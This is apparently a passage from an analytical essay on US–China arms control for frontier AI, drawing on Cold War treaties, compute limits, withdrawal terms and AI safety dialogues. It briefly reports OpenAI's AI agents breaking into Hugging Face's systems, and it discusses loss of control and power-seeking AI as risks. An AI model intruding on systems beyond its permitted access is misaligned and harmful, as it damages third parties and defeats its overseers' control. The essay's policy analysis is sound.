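| Human control of military decisions | Procedures and demonstrations | An army can change its software after the inspectors leave |

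Finke points out that a limit on computing power would slow AI without stopping it, because data and algorithms would keep improving. Rendall and colleagues expect these improvements to eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. A fixed limit would become less useful every year, so an agreement would have to lower it or use the delay to make AI safer.

A limit on computing power also cannot be as simple as the INF Treaty's complete ban, because the same data centre can run permitted services and train a forbidden model. Inspectors would have to determine how the chips had been used.

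Governments could start with something less ambitious. According to 1news.az, The Economist described three possible levels of cooperation between China and the United States. The two countries could discuss risks and write their own rules in parallel, agree on how to test models without sharing the results, or sign a formal agreement with joint tests and inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The first two reveal few secrets but give little proof that the other side is keeping its word. The American seismometers installed in 1986 also gave little proof, because the Soviet Union was not testing at the time, but they made later inspections easier to imagine.

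### How an agreement would end

A government deciding whether to join an agreement will also want to know how it could leave. Finke examined eight arms control and environmental agreements, including the ABM Treaty, START and the Paris Agreement, and found that none of them specified conditions under which the whole agreement would end. Most of their provisions on ending dealt with a single member withdrawing.

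This would be awkward for AI, because many supporters of a limit want it to last only until people know how to proceed safely. Finke's answer is a fixed initial period. A new organisation, set up at the start, would use that time to decide what evidence of safety would justify raising the limit. A country could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on an example in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up and begins to build a data centre. The fastest that a frontier AI data centre has been built so far is about four months, so members would have just enough time to respond. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice, and the Soviet Union had much longer in practice because SDI was years away from deployment.

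Moscow also had its countermeasures as insurance against an American withdrawal. Members of an AI agreement would want something similar, perhaps spare chips and trained staff, but these would also make the agreement easier to break. The Soviet countermeasures were safer in this respect, since most could only help missiles survive or get through a defence.

Finke sees a related weakness in any limits set for a fixed period. If companies expect the limits to expire, they can use the time to prepare for the day after, and they will lobby over whether to renew them. Some researchers have suggested giving each member a technical key that the others need to run their AI hardware, so that any of them could halt a violator's work. Finke thinks that without such a system, the main penalty for cheating would be damage to a country's reputation.

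### Who can overrule the developers

Shulman thinks the American and Chinese governments could stop their own companies from racing if they believed the danger was serious. They would need to be much more certain of the danger to do this while a foreign competitor continued. So far Washington has rarely tried to stop the race. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said "we have to be careful". In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but her party does not control the White House.

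The companies have sometimes stopped on their own. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In September, after another incident, it announced a wider pause for its most capable models and said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards. These responses to accidents show that a leading company can halt work at short notice, but they do not amount to leaving the race, because OpenAI intended to continue.

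Meanwhile, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had revised its safety policy in February 2026, dropping a commitment to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles Soviet linkage, since Anthropic's restraint now depends on what its rivals are doing. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. On its own, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step that didn't require anyone else's agreement.

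A president who wanted to overrule the companies would also need advice from people who do not work for them. Soviet leaders had trouble finding experts outside the weapons ministries, and the companies that build the newest AI systems likewise have the best information about them. Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry to earlier groups that had privileged information, wanted competitive policies and exaggerated foreign threats. They also note that in early 2025 the US government's efficiency campaign targeted recently hired staff, including many who worked on AI safety.

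Independent experts on AI are much easier to find than independent experts on Soviet missiles were. Many work at universities and publish freely, and Fujimoto and Benz want them to help lead research on arms control. The greater difficulty is that AI researchers still dispute whether superintelligence is likely or dangerous, so a leader who wants to hear that the danger is small can find a qualified person to say so. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. In 1986, by contrast, physicists in Moscow and Washington agreed on what a nuclear explosion would do.

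### Whether the rival reciprocates

The danger of losing control could make cooperation easier than it was in the nuclear arms race. The earlier example of two rivals and a weapon can show why. Suppose now that a system built in a hurry may escape control and harm everyone, so that both sides lose a further 3 if either or both of them build. Every result in the earlier table then falls by 3, except when both hold back:

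| | The rival builds | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −8 | 0 |

Each side now prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to do so, and to build only if it expects its rival to build. Inspections and reassurance can therefore be enough to stop the race, but only if both governments believe in the danger. A government that thinks the extra loss is zero will still prefer to build regardless of what its rival does.

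China and the United States have begun to talk about the danger. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name can mislead because Trump's officials use "superintelligence" for AI in general. The two leaders also agreed on a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

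In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let either country promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA noted that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quoted a more general account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

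None of these steps limits what either country may build. They are more like the agreements Moscow and Washington made to avoid accidents than like the INF Treaty. A promise to keep humans involved is easy to make and hard to check, so under signaling theory it should change an observer's view of the country that makes it only slightly, as the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests did.

Competition over chips has meanwhile intensified. Washington announced new restrictions days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness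 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports.

Some people in China already use arguments like those of Gorbachev's new thinking. According to The Economist, Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, told an audience at the US Capitol in April 2026 that if one country is not safe, none is. He and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, called for global efforts to regulate AI and even to slow it down. American sceptics doubt that Chinese officials mean it, pointing out that Chinese laboratories do relatively little safety work. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, thinks the statements are meant to make Americans look bad. Reagan's advisers suspected Gorbachev of similar motives in 1986, and it took inspections and the withdrawal of tanks to change many minds.

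Rendall and colleagues suggest a first step that needs less trust, which is to share research on keeping superintelligent systems under control. No country gains if its rival loses control of such a system, so each has a reason to share what it learns. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think sharing safety research would also signal a wish to avoid a race. The signal would be fairly weak, since even a government determined to win would want its rival's systems to stay under control, but the research would be useful whatever the motive for sharing it.

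Even this kind of help has limits. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that the more complex safety technologies required the two sides to work closely on technical details, which risked revealing sensitive information. Sharing AI safety research may carry the same risk, because a method for controlling an advanced model can also reveal how its developers built it.
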